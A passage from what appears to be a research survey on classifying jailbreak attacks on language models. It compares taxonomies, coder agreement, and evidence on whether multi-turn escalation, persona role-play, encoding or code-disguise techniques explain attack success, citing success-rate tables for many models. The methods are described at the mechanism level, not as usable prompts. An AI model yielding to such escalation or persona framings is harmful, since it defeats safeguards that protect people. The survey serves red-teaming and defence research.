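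The description also records whether each part of the attack appears in the system prompt, the message history, the user's main prompt, the tools or a follow-up turn. This helps when an attack uses fabricated dialogue. In Li and colleagues' attack, the persona text and the invented acknowledgement are in the message history, while the invitation to guess is in the final user prompt. A coder can record this without deciding whether the attack is role-play or multi-step.

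Timm and colleagues leave out attacks that repeatedly query the target and adapt to its replies, because such searches take a lot of resources to run at scale. They include prompts that a model has rewritten without seeing the target's replies, so MASTERKEY's finished rewriter would qualify but PAIR wouldn't. A variant with a follow-up has two turns but doesn't adapt, because the second message is the same regardless of the target's reply.

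Their tests also show a problem with the single-label approach. For each primitive, they compared the success rates of variants with and without it. Some primitives raised success rates across the two vulnerable models and all the types of harm tested, but others had mixed effects. The part of a combined attack that contributes most to its success could therefore differ from one target to another. If so, the same prompt may have different "dominant mechanisms" on different models.

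ReNeLLM's scenario would be a core strategy because it carries the request, and ReNeLLM's rewording operations most resemble transforms. But the leaderboard allows only one transform per variant, since applying several often makes a prompt unintelligible to models. A ReNeLLM prompt that has been both paraphrased and reordered would break this limit. The limit is a rule for building tests, so someone classifying an existing attack could ignore it, but the leaderboard's results wouldn't cover that combination of transforms.

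A list of parts also doesn't assign the attack an overall class. If ReNeLLM uses a different scenario for the next request, its list changes, and someone counting composites would record a new attack. A reader who wants to know how common ReNeLLM is would need its name as well as its parts. The list also omits any part missing from the catalogue it draws on, and Timm and colleagues don't claim that theirs is exhaustive.

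### A class for mixtures

Peláez-González and colleagues classify attacks by the weakness they exploit in the model's training. Mismatched generalization means the model learned something in pre-training that its safety training didn't cover, such as a rare language. Competing objectives means the prompt sets helpfulness against harmlessness, for example by adding a persona that must always comply. A lack of adversarial robustness means small changes to the input alter the model's behaviour. Attacks that exploit at least two of these weaknesses go into a fourth class, mixed attacks.

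They list ten mixed attacks on text models in four subgroups, one for each possible combination. ReNeLLM is a "noisy competing objectives" attack because its rewording exploits a lack of robustness and its scenario creates a competing objective. The subgroup shows both facts, which the label "mixed" alone would not, but it doesn't show what the attacker did. Case studies that used role-play or deliberate misspelling to provoke toxic replies from ChatGPT fall into the same subgroup, although they involve quite different work.

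Naming the subgroups is practical only because there are so few basic classes. With $n$ classes, there are $2^n - n - 1$ possible mixtures, which is 4 for three classes, 11 for the four families of Maple and colleagues, and 120 for the seven families of *Guarding the Guardrails*. Beyond three or four classes, giving an attack several labels is simpler and records the same information.

Classifying attacks by cause also requires coders to infer why an attack works, and the taxonomy's own placements show how uncertain this can be. In its mixed group, the taxonomy attributes ReNeLLM's word reordering to a robustness problem but FlipAttack's reordering of characters or words to mismatched generalization. The difference may be justified, since a heavily scrambled request is further from ordinary text than a lightly edited one. But the definition of a robustness attack refers only to "small perturbations"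 and doesn't specify how small they must be.

Peláez-González and colleagues put PAIR under competing objectives and TAP under adversarial robustness, even though TAP extends PAIR's procedure with a tree search. They also put MASTERKEY under robustness alone because it makes readable changes to prompts. But MASTERKEY rewrites existing jailbreaks, and if one of these uses a persona, the attack also creates a competing objective. The mixed class was available for such cases, but a coder has to notice the second technique before assigning the attack to that class.

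### How often coders agree

The only measured agreement on attack labels among these schemes is the raw 89% from the *SoK* on multi-turn jailbreaks, where two reviewers agreed on 40 of 45 methods. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for lucky agreement, compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 0 means that the coders agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they agreed on everything. The *SoK* doesn't report kappa, but it can be estimated from the final labels. The table shows how often two coders would agree if each assigned labels at random in the same proportions as the final labels.

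| Label | Methods with the label, of 45 | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue escalation | 40 | 80% |
| Strategy refinement | 32 | 59% |
| Trajectory branching | 8 | 71% |
| Session splitting | 3 | 88% |
| The complete set of labels | Seven different combinations | 34% |

Chance alone would produce 88% agreement on the session splitting label, so if the reviewers' overall figure of 89% were for that label alone, it would be almost no evidence that they applied it consistently. However, they probably counted a method as agreed only when its complete set of labels matched, which is harder to achieve. If so, chance agreement is about 34% and kappa is about 0.83, which is high.

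Agreement on an individual label could still be lower than that estimate. The disputes over online and offline work affect the refinement label, and those over coordinated branches affect the branching label. If all five disputes had been about branching, agreement on that label would be 89%, against 71% expected by chance, for a kappa of only 0.62. If all five had been about refinement, kappa for that label would be 0.73. The true values are probably higher because the disputes involved both labels, but the *SoK* doesn't give the breakdown.

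The reviewers may also not have coded independently. The *SoK* states that they agreed independently, but it also describes the second reviewer as checking the records and reviewing the label assignments. Someone who sees a colleague's answer first is more likely to accept it, and kappa can't correct for that. The sample is also small. With 40 agreements out of 45, a 95% confidence interval for the raw agreement rate is about 76% to 95%.

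There is less evidence of annotator agreement for the other schemes. Maple and colleagues call agreement between annotators a prerequisite for meaningful analysis, and MLCommons promotes the taxonomy's deterministic labelling, but its announcement gives no agreement figure. The one-leaf rule requires each coder to choose one answer, but coders may choose different ones. Peláez-González and colleagues report no agreement figure either. *Guarding the Guardrails* describes its annotation as manual without mentioning how many people labelled each conversation.

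Timm and colleagues report a kappa of 0.80 for agreement between two people on whether a response was a successful jailbreak. They did not need to test agreement on techniques, because they built the attacks themselves and knew which parts each one contained. Anyone using their list to describe attacks found elsewhere would have to identify the parts from the prompt, and the published kappa does not measure how reliably people can do that.

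The *SoK*'s reviewers also had better evidence than most people who classify attacks will have. They worked from research papers that explained each method, its workflow and its evaluation, and they went back to them to settle disputes. Someone classifying a real incident may have only the provider's logs.

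## Testing whether the number of turns explains success

Turns are easy to count once coders agree on what a turn is, but the count is a useful basis for a class only if the number of turns itself makes multi-turn attacks behave differently from single-turn attacks. Multi-turn attacks usually also send more queries, put more text into the target's context, ask questions in a deliberate order and let the attacker react to each reply. Any of these differences could make them succeed more often.

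A multi-turn attacker also has a built-in advantage. *SEMA* (2026), which trains a model to conduct multi-turn attacks, describes single-turn attacks as "merely a special case" of them. An attacker allowed ten turns can stop after one, so the best possible ten-turn attack is at least as good as the best possible one-turn attack. A higher success rate for multi-turn attacks is therefore weak evidence that the number of turns explains success, unless the single-turn attacker had a similar budget.

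### Human attackers against defended models

The best-known evidence for a real difference dates from 2024 and produced the MHJ collection of jailbreaks. Li, Han and colleagues, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, asked experienced red-teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, to jailbreak four defended versions of Llama 3 8B through a chat interface. (This is Nathaniel Li's group, a different one from the two Li groups mentioned earlier.)

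Two of the defences, RR and CYGNET, alter the model's internal representations to make harmful output less likely. LAT trains the model to withstand disturbances to those representations, and DERTA trains it to refuse later in a reply as well as at the start. The attackers worked on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and each attacker had up to 30 minutes per request. A second person started afresh if the first had only partial success, and a third tried if a reviewer rejected a claimed success, so attackers could spend up to 90 minutes in total on a single request.

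For comparison, the researchers ran six automated attacks, including PAIR and a gradient-based suffix search. None of them held a conversation with the target.

| Defence | Human attackers | Any of the automated attacks | Best single automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (from an earlier paper) | 0% (from an earlier paper) |

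The gaps are far too large to be chance, and they gave anyone who had tested a defence only with automated single-turn attacks strong reason to doubt their results. The automated attacks had some advantages too. Two of the six could read the model's weights and gradients, which the human attackers couldn't, and the combined column counts a request as broken if any of the six succeeded.

The results for RR and LAT are harder to attribute to effort alone. Automated attacks succeeded at similar rates against the two defences, 8.3% and 10.0%, but human attackers broke LAT much more often than RR. Extra effort should raise both rates, but it doesn't obviously explain the large gap between them. Human conversations may have exposed a weakness in LAT that the automated attacks didn't. But the group of attackers varied between defences, so differences in skill could also have contributed.

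The study can't show that the number of turns made the difference, because it had no condition in which the same people could send only one message. The human attackers could also send as many queries as they wanted within their time limit and choose among three settings for the randomness of the model's replies. Nathaniel Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison and suggest a single-turn restriction for future work.

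About 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks used more than one turn. That figure reflects how people chose to work when they were free to continue, and some of these attacks might have succeeded in one message. Only one of the study's seven tactics, asking a series of harmless-looking questions that add up to a harmful request, depends entirely on having several turns. Two of the others, obfuscation and direct requests, worked against all four defences.

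The budgets were even less equal in a second experiment, on a model trained to forget dangerous biological knowledge. Human attackers recovered 51.2% of the answers to 43 questions, compared with 25.6% for the automated attacks combined. The humans spent 240 hours, or more than five hours per question, and could choose which questions to attempt.

### Conversations rewritten as single prompts

One way to test whether the number of turns matters is to put the same messages into a single prompt. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) merged the attacker's messages from each of the 537 conversations in MHJ into one prompt, using three fixed formats: a bulleted list, a numbered list and a short piece of code. The target then answered the whole series in one reply.

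The test covered four models from 2024. A response counted as a success if it scored at least 0.25 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

| Target | Original conversation | Single prompt, lowest to highest of three formats | Best of the three formats for each conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2% to 85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2% to 63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8% to 88.8% | 95.9% |
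| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% to 88.6% | 95.5% |

Ha and colleagues emphasise that converting conversations into single prompts raised the success rate by up to 17.5 percentage points, from 71.5% to 89.0% on GPT-4o, but that comparison gives the single prompt three tries and the conversation one. When each format has one try, converting the conversations made little consistent difference to how often they worked. The single prompt did better in six of the twelve comparisons and worse in the other six. With 537 conversations, each rate has a margin of error of roughly three or four points, so some of these differences could be noise.

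Combining the questions into one prompt did affect how harmful the answers were. Ha and colleagues also counted responses with the maximum harmfulness score, and the original conversations produced more of them in ten of the twelve comparisons. On GPT-4o mini, the share of maximum scores fell from 31.7% for the original conversations to between 15.6% and 22.9% for the combined prompts. The target model may have given each question less attention when it had to answer all of them at once, though the experiment didn't test this.

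Converting the conversations into single prompts also made the attacks easier for one filter to catch. Llama Guard 3, a model that checks inputs and outputs, classified 66.1% of the original conversations as safe, compared with 56.6% to 58.5% of the single prompts, depending on which of three formats was used. Ha and colleagues claim that single prompts evade safeguards better, but here that is true only when the best format is picked for each attack, which raises the share classified as safe to 71.0%.

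These results suggest that most of the attacks didn't need a long exchange. The average input fell from 2,732 tokens, including the target's earlier replies, to 1,096. The conversion removes the attacker's chance to read the target's answers and respond to them. But some gradual build-up remains, because the target's answers to milder questions still become part of the context, as in SequentialBreak.

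In this experiment, even the original conversations were not adapted to the replies of the models being tested. MHJ leaves out the defended models' replies, so Ha and colleagues could only replay the attackers' messages to new targets. A message that a person had written in response to one model's refusal now followed whatever another model happened to say. The experiment therefore compares a fixed script with a merged version of the same script, and doesn't measure how well a person who was free to adapt would have done.

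The converted conversations were also all attacks that had already succeeded. A red-teamer may need several exchanges to discover which framing a model accepts, even if the finished attack fits into one prompt. Multiple turns could therefore help someone find an attack without being needed to repeat it.

Some attacks do seem to need a real multi-turn conversation. Ha and colleagues found that telling the model to continue after a refusal tended to become less effective in a single prompt, where there is no refusal to continue from, while irrelevant distracting instructions became more effective. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) likewise found that the same content could produce different results depending on how the input was structured. Protection against single-turn attacks didn't guarantee protection against multi-turn attacks, or the reverse.

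Under the usual definitions, merging a conversation into one prompt turns a multi-turn attack into a single-turn one. In these tests, merging poorly predicted whether the attack would succeed, but it did affect how severe the answer was and how often a filter detected the attack.

### How much repeated attempts can explain

A ten-turn conversation gives the attacker ten queries, so a fair comparison would also allow a single-turn attack ten separate prompts. How much the extra prompts would help depends on how widely the requests vary in difficulty. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) examined this variation for an attack that keeps sampling variations of a prompt until one works. The number of attempts needed was spread approximately evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about as many requests needed 10 to 100 attempts as needed 100 to 1,000.

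Suppose that each request in a test set takes between 1 and 10,000 attempts to succeed, and that the requests are spread evenly over this range on a logarithmic scale. A quarter of them will succeed within 10 attempts, half within 100 and three-quarters within 1,000. If a tester allows one attack 10 attempts and another 100, the second will appear 25 percentage points better even if the two are equally good.

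*MT-JailBench* similarly shows that unequal budgets distort comparisons among multi-turn attacks. It split five attacks, including Crescendo, into interchangeable parts and gave each attack the same limits on turns, retries, queries and strategies. Some attacks lost much of their advantage, and the ranking changed. It also changed when a different judge scored the same outputs.

*MT-JailBench* then varied the parts of the attacks one at a time. The method of writing prompts accounted for most of the differences in success, while revising failed prompts and deciding when to retry or restart gave moderate gains. Repeatedly sampling from one fixed strategy could do as well as more elaborate ways of inventing new ones. This weakens the assumption that sophisticated multi-turn attacks succeed because of their sophistication. However, the paper compares conversations only with other conversations,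 so it can't show whether repeated single prompts would do as well.

### Gradual escalation against persistent rephrasing

The *SoK* on multi-turn jailbreaks, from August 2026, comes closer to a direct test. It tested three approaches on 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench test set. The direct approach asked once. The persistent approach asked again after refusals, with minor changes in wording, up to ten times. The gradual approach used FITD to move from safe topics to the harmful request, also within ten turns. GPT-4o judged the replies.

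| Target | Direct request | Persistent rephrasing | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Persistence added only two to six percentage points to the success rate of a direct request, while escalation's success rate was 35 to 59 points higher than persistence's. With 100 requests per target, chance can't explain the gap between escalation and persistence. All four targets date from 2024, so the rates themselves may not apply to newer models.

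These results support the view that a conversation can do more than give the attacker extra chances. They also show that the number of turns explains success poorly. Persistent rephrasing and gradual escalation are both multi-turn attacks and had the same turn limit, but rephrasing was barely better than asking once.

The persistent approach was a weak form of repetition, however. If each of ten tries on GPT-4o had an independent 12% chance of success, the expected share of requests that succeed at least once would be

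$$1-(1-0.12)^{10} \approx 72\%.$$

This is almost the same as the rate for gradual escalation, but persistence reached only 18%, so its attempts were clearly far from independent. Some requests are probably much harder than others, so an attacker who fails once is likely to fail again. The retries also took place in one continuing conversation, so the target's earlier refusals of the same request were still in its context.

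An attacker could reduce the first problem by making larger changes to the prompt, as PAIR does, and avoid the second by opening a new session for each attempt. The *SoK* tested neither. Its experiment shows that escalation beats minor rephrasing after a refusal, but not whether it would beat ten varied prompts in fresh sessions.

The gradual approach also changes several things at once, since it introduces harmless material, orders the questions by sensitivity and responds to resistance. *MT-JailBench* classifies FITD's control of the conversation as "refusal-guided", so the attack does more than follow a script that gets steadily more sensitive. The two approaches had the same turn limit but not necessarily the same amount of text, because a refusal is usually much shorter than an answer. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of escalation from that of longer context.

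### The order and pace of the questions

A second experiment in the *SoK* isolates the effect of order more closely. It used MRCJ, an attack in which a prepared series of questions, each labelled with its level of malice, leads up to the final harmful one. The researchers compared three schedules with the same number of turns: questions of increasing malice, repeated mild questions, and questions of mixed malice in random order. They tested each schedule with 50 final questions on seven open models, all from before 2025.

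| Target | Increasing malice | Repeated mild questions | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna 13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama 3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

The *SoK* describes increasing malice as the strongest schedule on every model, but its results include three ties. Repeated mild questions did just as well on both Vicuna models, and a random order did just as well on Mistral. Several of the other differences are small in absolute terms. Each final question counts for two percentage points, so increasing malice beat repetition on Qwen2 by only two questions. Llama 3 is the only model on which increasing malice had a large advantage over both alternatives.

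Neither alternative isolates the effect of gradual progression. Repeating mild questions keeps the number of turns constant but removes the more malicious questions, so a difference in success could come from those questions themselves rather than their order. A random order keeps the range of malice but changes which question comes just before the harmful one. It may also put a very malicious question early, where it could provoke a refusal that stays in the conversation history.

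Repetition alone seems to have raised success substantially. The *SoK* reports how much each schedule raised success but doesn't define the starting point. The numbers fit a comparison between the first round and the last. If so, repeated mild questions raised success from 0% to 46% on Llama 3 and from 0% to 66% on ChatGLM, without any escalation. The longer context could explain this, as could the extra chances to succeed if the harmful question was asked in every round.

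A third experiment kept the number of steps and the final level of malice fixed and varied only the pace. Seven four-step schedules produced final success rates between 20% and 96% on Llama 3. The most successful of these reached only 28% on Qwen2, where a steady increase reached 100%. Attacks with the same number of steps can therefore have very different success rates, and the best pace for one model can be among the worst for another.

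More steps didn't always help, either. One schedule on Qwen2 succeeded 90% of the time after the second step but only 10% after the fourth and last.

The steady schedule in this experiment resembles the increasing-malice schedule in the previous one, and the *SoK* states that both experiments used the same targets, datasets and evaluation procedure. Yet the steady schedule scored 96% on ChatGLM and 68% on Llama 3, while the increasing-malice schedule scored 74% and 82%. Some details, such as the sampled questions, may have differed. Still, differences of 14 and 22 points between similar conditions are a good reason not to rely on an advantage of four or eight points in the ordering experiment.

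### Adapting to the target's replies

The *SoK* also compared three versions of X-Teaming, an attack in which several models plan and carry out a conversation. The first version follows a single plan. The second chooses from a pool of plans using numerical scores for how well each has worked. The third has an attacker model read the whole conversation and decide what to do next. The researchers gave all three versions seven turns and the same number of retries, and again used JailbreakBench requests.

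| Target | One fixed plan | Plans chosen by score | Attacker model reads the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77% | 81% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 64% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 60% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 27% | 34% | 47% |

Success rose at each stage on all four targets, by 20 to 28 percentage points in total. The number of turns stayed the same, so it can't explain the improvement. Adaptation is the obvious explanation, but the second and third versions also had more plans to choose from. The *SoK* acknowledges that it compares whole configurations and doesn't isolate their components.

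The fixed plan did surprisingly well, succeeding on 54% of requests to GPT-4o, compared with 18% for persistent rephrasing in the earlier experiment. On the three targets that appear in both experiments, moving from persistent rephrasing to a fixed plan raised the success rate more than moving from a fixed plan to the fully adaptive version. The comparison is rough because the attacks came from different programs and had different turn limits. The attacker model may also have adjusted its wording even when the plan was fixed. Still, much of the benefit of a planned conversation doesn't seem to depend on changing the plan in response to the target.

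Another test suggests that the content of an attack's plan affects its success. ActorAttack can approach the same goal through several lines of questioning. When the researchers increased the number of lines from one to five, success rose on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, with diminishing gains. Part of this rise comes from making more attempts, since a success on any line counts. When they kept three lines but removed the reasoning that links the questions in each one, success fell substantially. The *SoK* concludes that this reasoning contributed more than the variety of approaches.

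### Newer models and comparisons between papers

Gemini 3.1 Flash is the most recent target in these controlled tests. Its rates are the lowest in the table, but the strongest version still succeeded on 47% of requests. As on older models, better planning and adaptation raised success. However, the *SoK* didn't test direct requests or persistent rephrasing on Gemini 3.1 Flash, so its results don't show whether going from one turn to several raises success on that model.

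Comparing a single-turn success rate from one paper with a multi-turn rate from another would not safely fill this gap, if only because the papers may judge success differently. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing judging methods on the same 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, after removing responses with obvious refusal phrases. People had labelled a response successful only if it showed an understanding of the harmful request and answered it completely.

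The judges recognised between 0% and 98.6% of the truly successful responses. The published error rates imply a success rate of about 22% according to the human labels, but one judge would report 0% and another about 92% for the same attacks and responses. Because the judges define success differently, their rates shouldn't be compared with each other.

A lenient judge can overstate the success of multi-turn attacks. The target may cooperate fully with a question that has drifted away from the original goal, and a lenient judge will count that as a success. Huang and colleagues found that some published attacks scored much lower under their stricter judge, especially attacks that restate, split up or repeatedly revise the request.

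Studies also differ in which reply they judge. Ha and colleagues and Huang and colleagues judge the last reply in a conversation. This can miss an attack that succeeds before the final turn or obtains a harmful answer in several parts. The *SoK* counts a success if any reply within the turn limit is harmful enough, which gives a longer conversation more chances to succeed.

On GPT-4o, Ha and colleagues report a 71.5% success rate for replayed human conversations, and the *SoK* reports 71% for gradual escalation. These similar rates don't show that human and automated conversations are equally effective, because the papers used different scoring rules and success thresholds. Ha and colleagues also selected conversations that had already worked on other models, whereas the *SoK* figure comes from an attack generated for a standard set of requests.

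Ulurmak and Kurban conclude that success rates for single attempts, repeated attempts and conversations measure different quantities, and that researchers shouldn't combine them into one curve unless the tests share the same attacks, judges and sampling rules. For multi-turn tests, they ask testers to report the maximum number of turns, whether the conversation resets between trials, and whether success means one harmful reply or a completed harmful task. They also ask for the model version, system prompt and sampling settings, because changing any of these changes the system being tested.

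A cleaner test of the boundary would use the same requests, target version, judge and query limit throughout. It would compare four conditions: separate prompts in fresh sessions, a scripted conversation, the same script merged into one prompt, and a conversation that adapts to each reply. Comparing the scripted conversation with the separate prompts would show how much a planned conversation improves on repeated attempts. Comparing it with the merged script would show whether the breaks between turns matter, and comparing it with the adaptive conversation would show how much an attacker gains by reading the replies. None of the experiments described here includes all four conditions.

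## Testing whether technique classes predict anything

Knowing that an attack uses role-play helps a defender only if role-play attacks share something beyond what defines them. They might succeed at similar rates, cause similar activity inside the model, or fail against the same safeguards. Researchers have published evidence on all three, though few set out to test a classification.

### Variation within and between classes

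A difference between class averages isn't enough to show that a class is useful. Suppose a tester runs three role-play attacks and three encoding attacks on one model. The table gives two invented sets of results with the same class averages in both, 40% for role-play and 20% for encoding.

| | Role-play attacks | Encoding attacks | Share of variation that lies between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
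| First set | 38%, 40%, 42% | 18%, 20%, 22% | 97% |
| Second set | 10%, 40%, 70% | 0%, 20%, 40% | 19% |

The last column comes from a standard calculation:

$$\text{share}=\frac{\sum_c n_c(\bar{x}_c-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the success rate of attack $i$, $\bar{x}_c$ is the average success rate in class $c$, $n_c$ is the number of attacks in that class, and $\bar{x}$ is the average over all attacks. The numerator is 600 in both sets, while the denominator is 616 in the first and 3,200 in the second.

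In the first set, the class label gives a good estimate of any attack's success rate. In the second, a tester who picked one attack from each class could get the ranking wrong, because the role-play attack does no better than the encoding attack in three of the nine possible pairs.

Even random classes account for some of the variation. For $n$ attacks in $k$ classes, their expected share is $(k-1)/(n-1)$, which is 20% here, so the second set gives no sign that the classes matter. The calculation should leave out classes with a single attack, because they have no internal variation and make the scheme look better than it is.

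The test needs results for individual attacks, with at least two attacks in each class. The attacks should be run on the same models, with the same requests, and scored by the same judge.

### Success by category in the MLCommons benchmark

Version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark tests the most recent models of any of the large comparisons, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-OSS 120B. The overall rate of unsafe replies under attack was 18.65%, but this figure combines techniques with very different results. Maple and colleagues report results for eleven attacks in seven of their taxonomy's eight categories. They dropped a twelfth attack, from the content framing and deception category, because of a problem with their automated judge.

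| Category | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|
| Role-play and templates | 35.7% |
| Wrappers and schemas (rigid formats such as JSON) | 32.8% |
| Encoding, direct overrides and two kinds of perturbation | 12.0% to 14.9% |
| Plain requests, for comparison | 11.1% |

Attacks that supply a story or a rigid output format succeeded much more often than attacks that mainly change the spelling or wording. Technique also seems to matter more than the type of harm requested. Success rates differ by almost 24 percentage points between the highest and lowest technique categories, and by about 8 between the highest and lowest types of harm.

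The evidence for each category is thin, however. With eleven attacks in seven categories, at least three categories must contain only one attack, so the result for each of those categories reflects a single attack. MLCommons doesn't reveal which attacks it used or how each one performed, partly to stop developers from training models against them. This is a reasonable precaution, but it rules out comparing attacks within a category.

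The benchmark's testers also treated attacks in a category as interchangeable. When an attack produced an invalid prompt, they replaced it with a prompt from another attack in the same category. They had also chosen each attack's settings by trying various ones on about 15 other requests and keeping the most successful. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that success varies too much across settings for one setting to represent an attack. It is even harder for one attack to represent a whole category.

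The ranking may also depend on the models. Attacks raised the unsafe rate by about 21 points on average for the three smaller models but lowered it for three of the five larger ones, so the category averages could mostly describe the smaller models. Maple and colleagues suggest that encoding may have scored poorly because some models couldn't decode the request. If so, the low rate reflects a lack of ability rather than good safeguards. The judge's error rate may also differ between attack formats.

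Other comparisons by family have similar limits. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, students attacked a small model, and their success rates ranged only from 9.4% for encoding and obfuscation to 17.2% for data poisoning. One conversation could also count towards several families. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that which of four families was strongest depended on the target. One-shot persuasion succeeded in 7.63% of attempts against Claude Fable 5.1, close to the rate for a full tree search, but in only 0.42% against the closely related Fable 5, an eighteenfold difference.

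### Success rates for individual attacks

*JailbreakRadar*, by Chu and colleagues, reports enough detail for the test. They ran 17 attacks with 160 forbidden questions on nine models, all from before 2025. Their six classes are: prompts that people had shared online, obfuscation, heuristic search (which mutates existing jailbreaks), feedback (which revises a prompt using scores or gradients), fine-tuning an attacker model, and changing only the target's sampling settings.

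Some attacks need access to a model's internal workings, so the researchers could run all 17 on only five open models. The table gives averages for those five.

| Class | Individual attacks | Class average |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 35%, 37%, 41% | 38% |
| Obfuscation | 6%, 13%, 13%, 52% | 21% |
| Heuristic search | 53%, 70%, 85% | 69% |
| Feedback | 45%, 53%, 57%, 57% | 53% |
| Fine-tuned attacker model | 34%, 39% | 37% |
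| Sampling settings | 68% | Only one attack |

Leaving out the last class, 70% of the variation lies between classes, compared with an expected 27% for random classes, which is evidence that the labels predict success. The main exception is DrAttack, which succeeded 52% of the time, while the other three obfuscation attacks each succeeded at most 13% of the time. DrAttack substitutes harmless-looking synonyms, whereas the others use Base64 or translation into Zulu, which these small models often couldn't follow. Most obfuscation attacks did worse than plain questions, which succeeded about 40% of the time because the set included subjects that models readily discuss, such as political campaigning.

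The pattern is much weaker on the other four models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and DeepSeek-V3. Eleven attacks ran on all nine models and belong to classes with at least two such attacks. For these eleven, the share between classes is 66% on the five open models but 36% on the other four, barely above the 30% expected by chance. On GPT-4, for example, one human-written prompt succeeded 62% of the time and another 8%.

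The *SoK* on robustness gives results for 13 attacks on ten models from 2023 to 2025. In its largest class, attacks that use a human-designed strategy, results range from 26% for DrAttack to 67% for ReNeLLM.

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested 19 single-prompt attacks on six models. They gave every attack in a class the same number of queries, but this number ranged from 5 to 80 across classes. Classes with more queries therefore look stronger, since even plain requests succeeded 23% of the time with 5 queries and 37% with 80. Subtracting the success rate of plain requests at the same number of queries lowers the share of variation in success rates that lies between classes from 68% to 54%.

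| Results | Attacks and classes compared | Share between classes | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *JailbreakRadar*, five open models | 16 in 5 | 70% | 27% |
| *JailbreakRadar*, other four models | 11 in 4 | 36% | 30% |
| *SoK* on robustness, ten models | 10 in 4 | 41% | 33% |
| Luo and Han, six models | 19 in 5 | 54% | 22% |
| Luo and Han, Claude Sonnet 4 only | 19 in 5 | 18% | 22% |

These shares are rough, because each depends on fewer than twenty attacks. Most of the variation between Luo and Han's classes comes from one class, "disguise" attacks, which hide a request inside another task. Even within that class, results were inconsistent on Claude Sonnet 4, the newest of the six models, where the four disguise attacks succeeded on 60%, 24%, 0% and 0% of requests.

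Some of the similarity within classes also comes from closely related attacks. TAP extends PAIR, two of the three human-written prompts in *JailbreakRadar* are versions of the same "developer mode" idea, and several of Luo and Han's optimised suffixes derive from one method. Two versions of one attack will probably behave alike, so any scheme that groups them together would probably show some similarity within its classes.

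### Whether the same classes do well in different studies

None of these studies uses Cui and colleagues' subclasses, but seven of Luo and Han's attacks fit one of them fairly clearly. Relative to plain requests, two integration attacks gained 52 and 58 percentage points, two obfuscation attacks gained 25 and 35, and three role-play attacks gained between 1 and 16. The gains don't overlap between subclasses, which looks like strong support for the scheme, although the role-play attacks had only 5 queries per request and the others had 36.

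The ranking doesn't hold in other studies. Role-play came last among these seven attacks but first in the MLCommons benchmark, and in *JailbreakRadar* the human-written persona prompts beat Base64 and Zulu. This is probably because "role-play" covers prompts with very different histories. Luo and Han tested three famous personas that had circulated online for years. On GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, these did worse than plain requests, which Luo and Han attribute to safety training against fixed personas. MLCommons chose the most successful settings of attacks it hasn't named. A developer can train a model to recognise a well-known persona without protecting it against a new one, so a prompt's age and fame may predict its success better than its class does.

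Attacks that use structured formats have performed more consistently. Wrappers and schemas came second in the MLCommons benchmark, and an attack that disguises a request as code completion did well in both Luo and Han's tests and the *SoK*. But it succeeded only 24% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.

Success rates can differ as much between studies as between classes. DrAttack succeeded on GPT-3.5 80% of the time in *JailbreakRadar* and 26.5% of the time in the *SoK*, which used different requests and a different judge. A class average that combines results from several papers could therefore reflect how the papers ran their tests more than how well the technique works.

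*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) uses a statistical model that comes closer to what a proper test needs. It estimates the effect of each attack strategy while allowing for differences between target models, testers and prompts. The prompts differed greatly, with a standard deviation of 1.92 on the log-odds scale. If an average prompt had a 10% chance of success, one that was a standard deviation more effective would have about a 43% chance, and one that was a standard deviation less effective would have about 2%. A test of classes could add a separate term for each attack:

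$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\mu+c_{\text{class}}+a_{\text{attack}}+r_{\text{request}}+m_{\text{model}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success and $\mu$ is a constant. The classes are informative if the $c$ terms vary a lot compared with the $a$ terms, which describe how far each attack departs from its class. To allow for cases like Fable 5.1, the test would also need to let a class's effect differ between models.

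Some variation would remain even with perfect classes. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that when a prompt worked at least nine times in ten on one model, it was as reliable on a second model trained by the same recipe only 61% of the time. Of 3,212 prompts, only 4.7% were this reliable on all twelve models in one comparison. A class could still predict an overall success rate, because averages over many prompts vary less than results for single prompts, but it can't be expected to predict whether a particular prompt will work on a particular model.

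### Activity inside the model

Attacks with similar success rates might still work in different ways. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, and researchers can check whether different jailbreaks produce similar activations.

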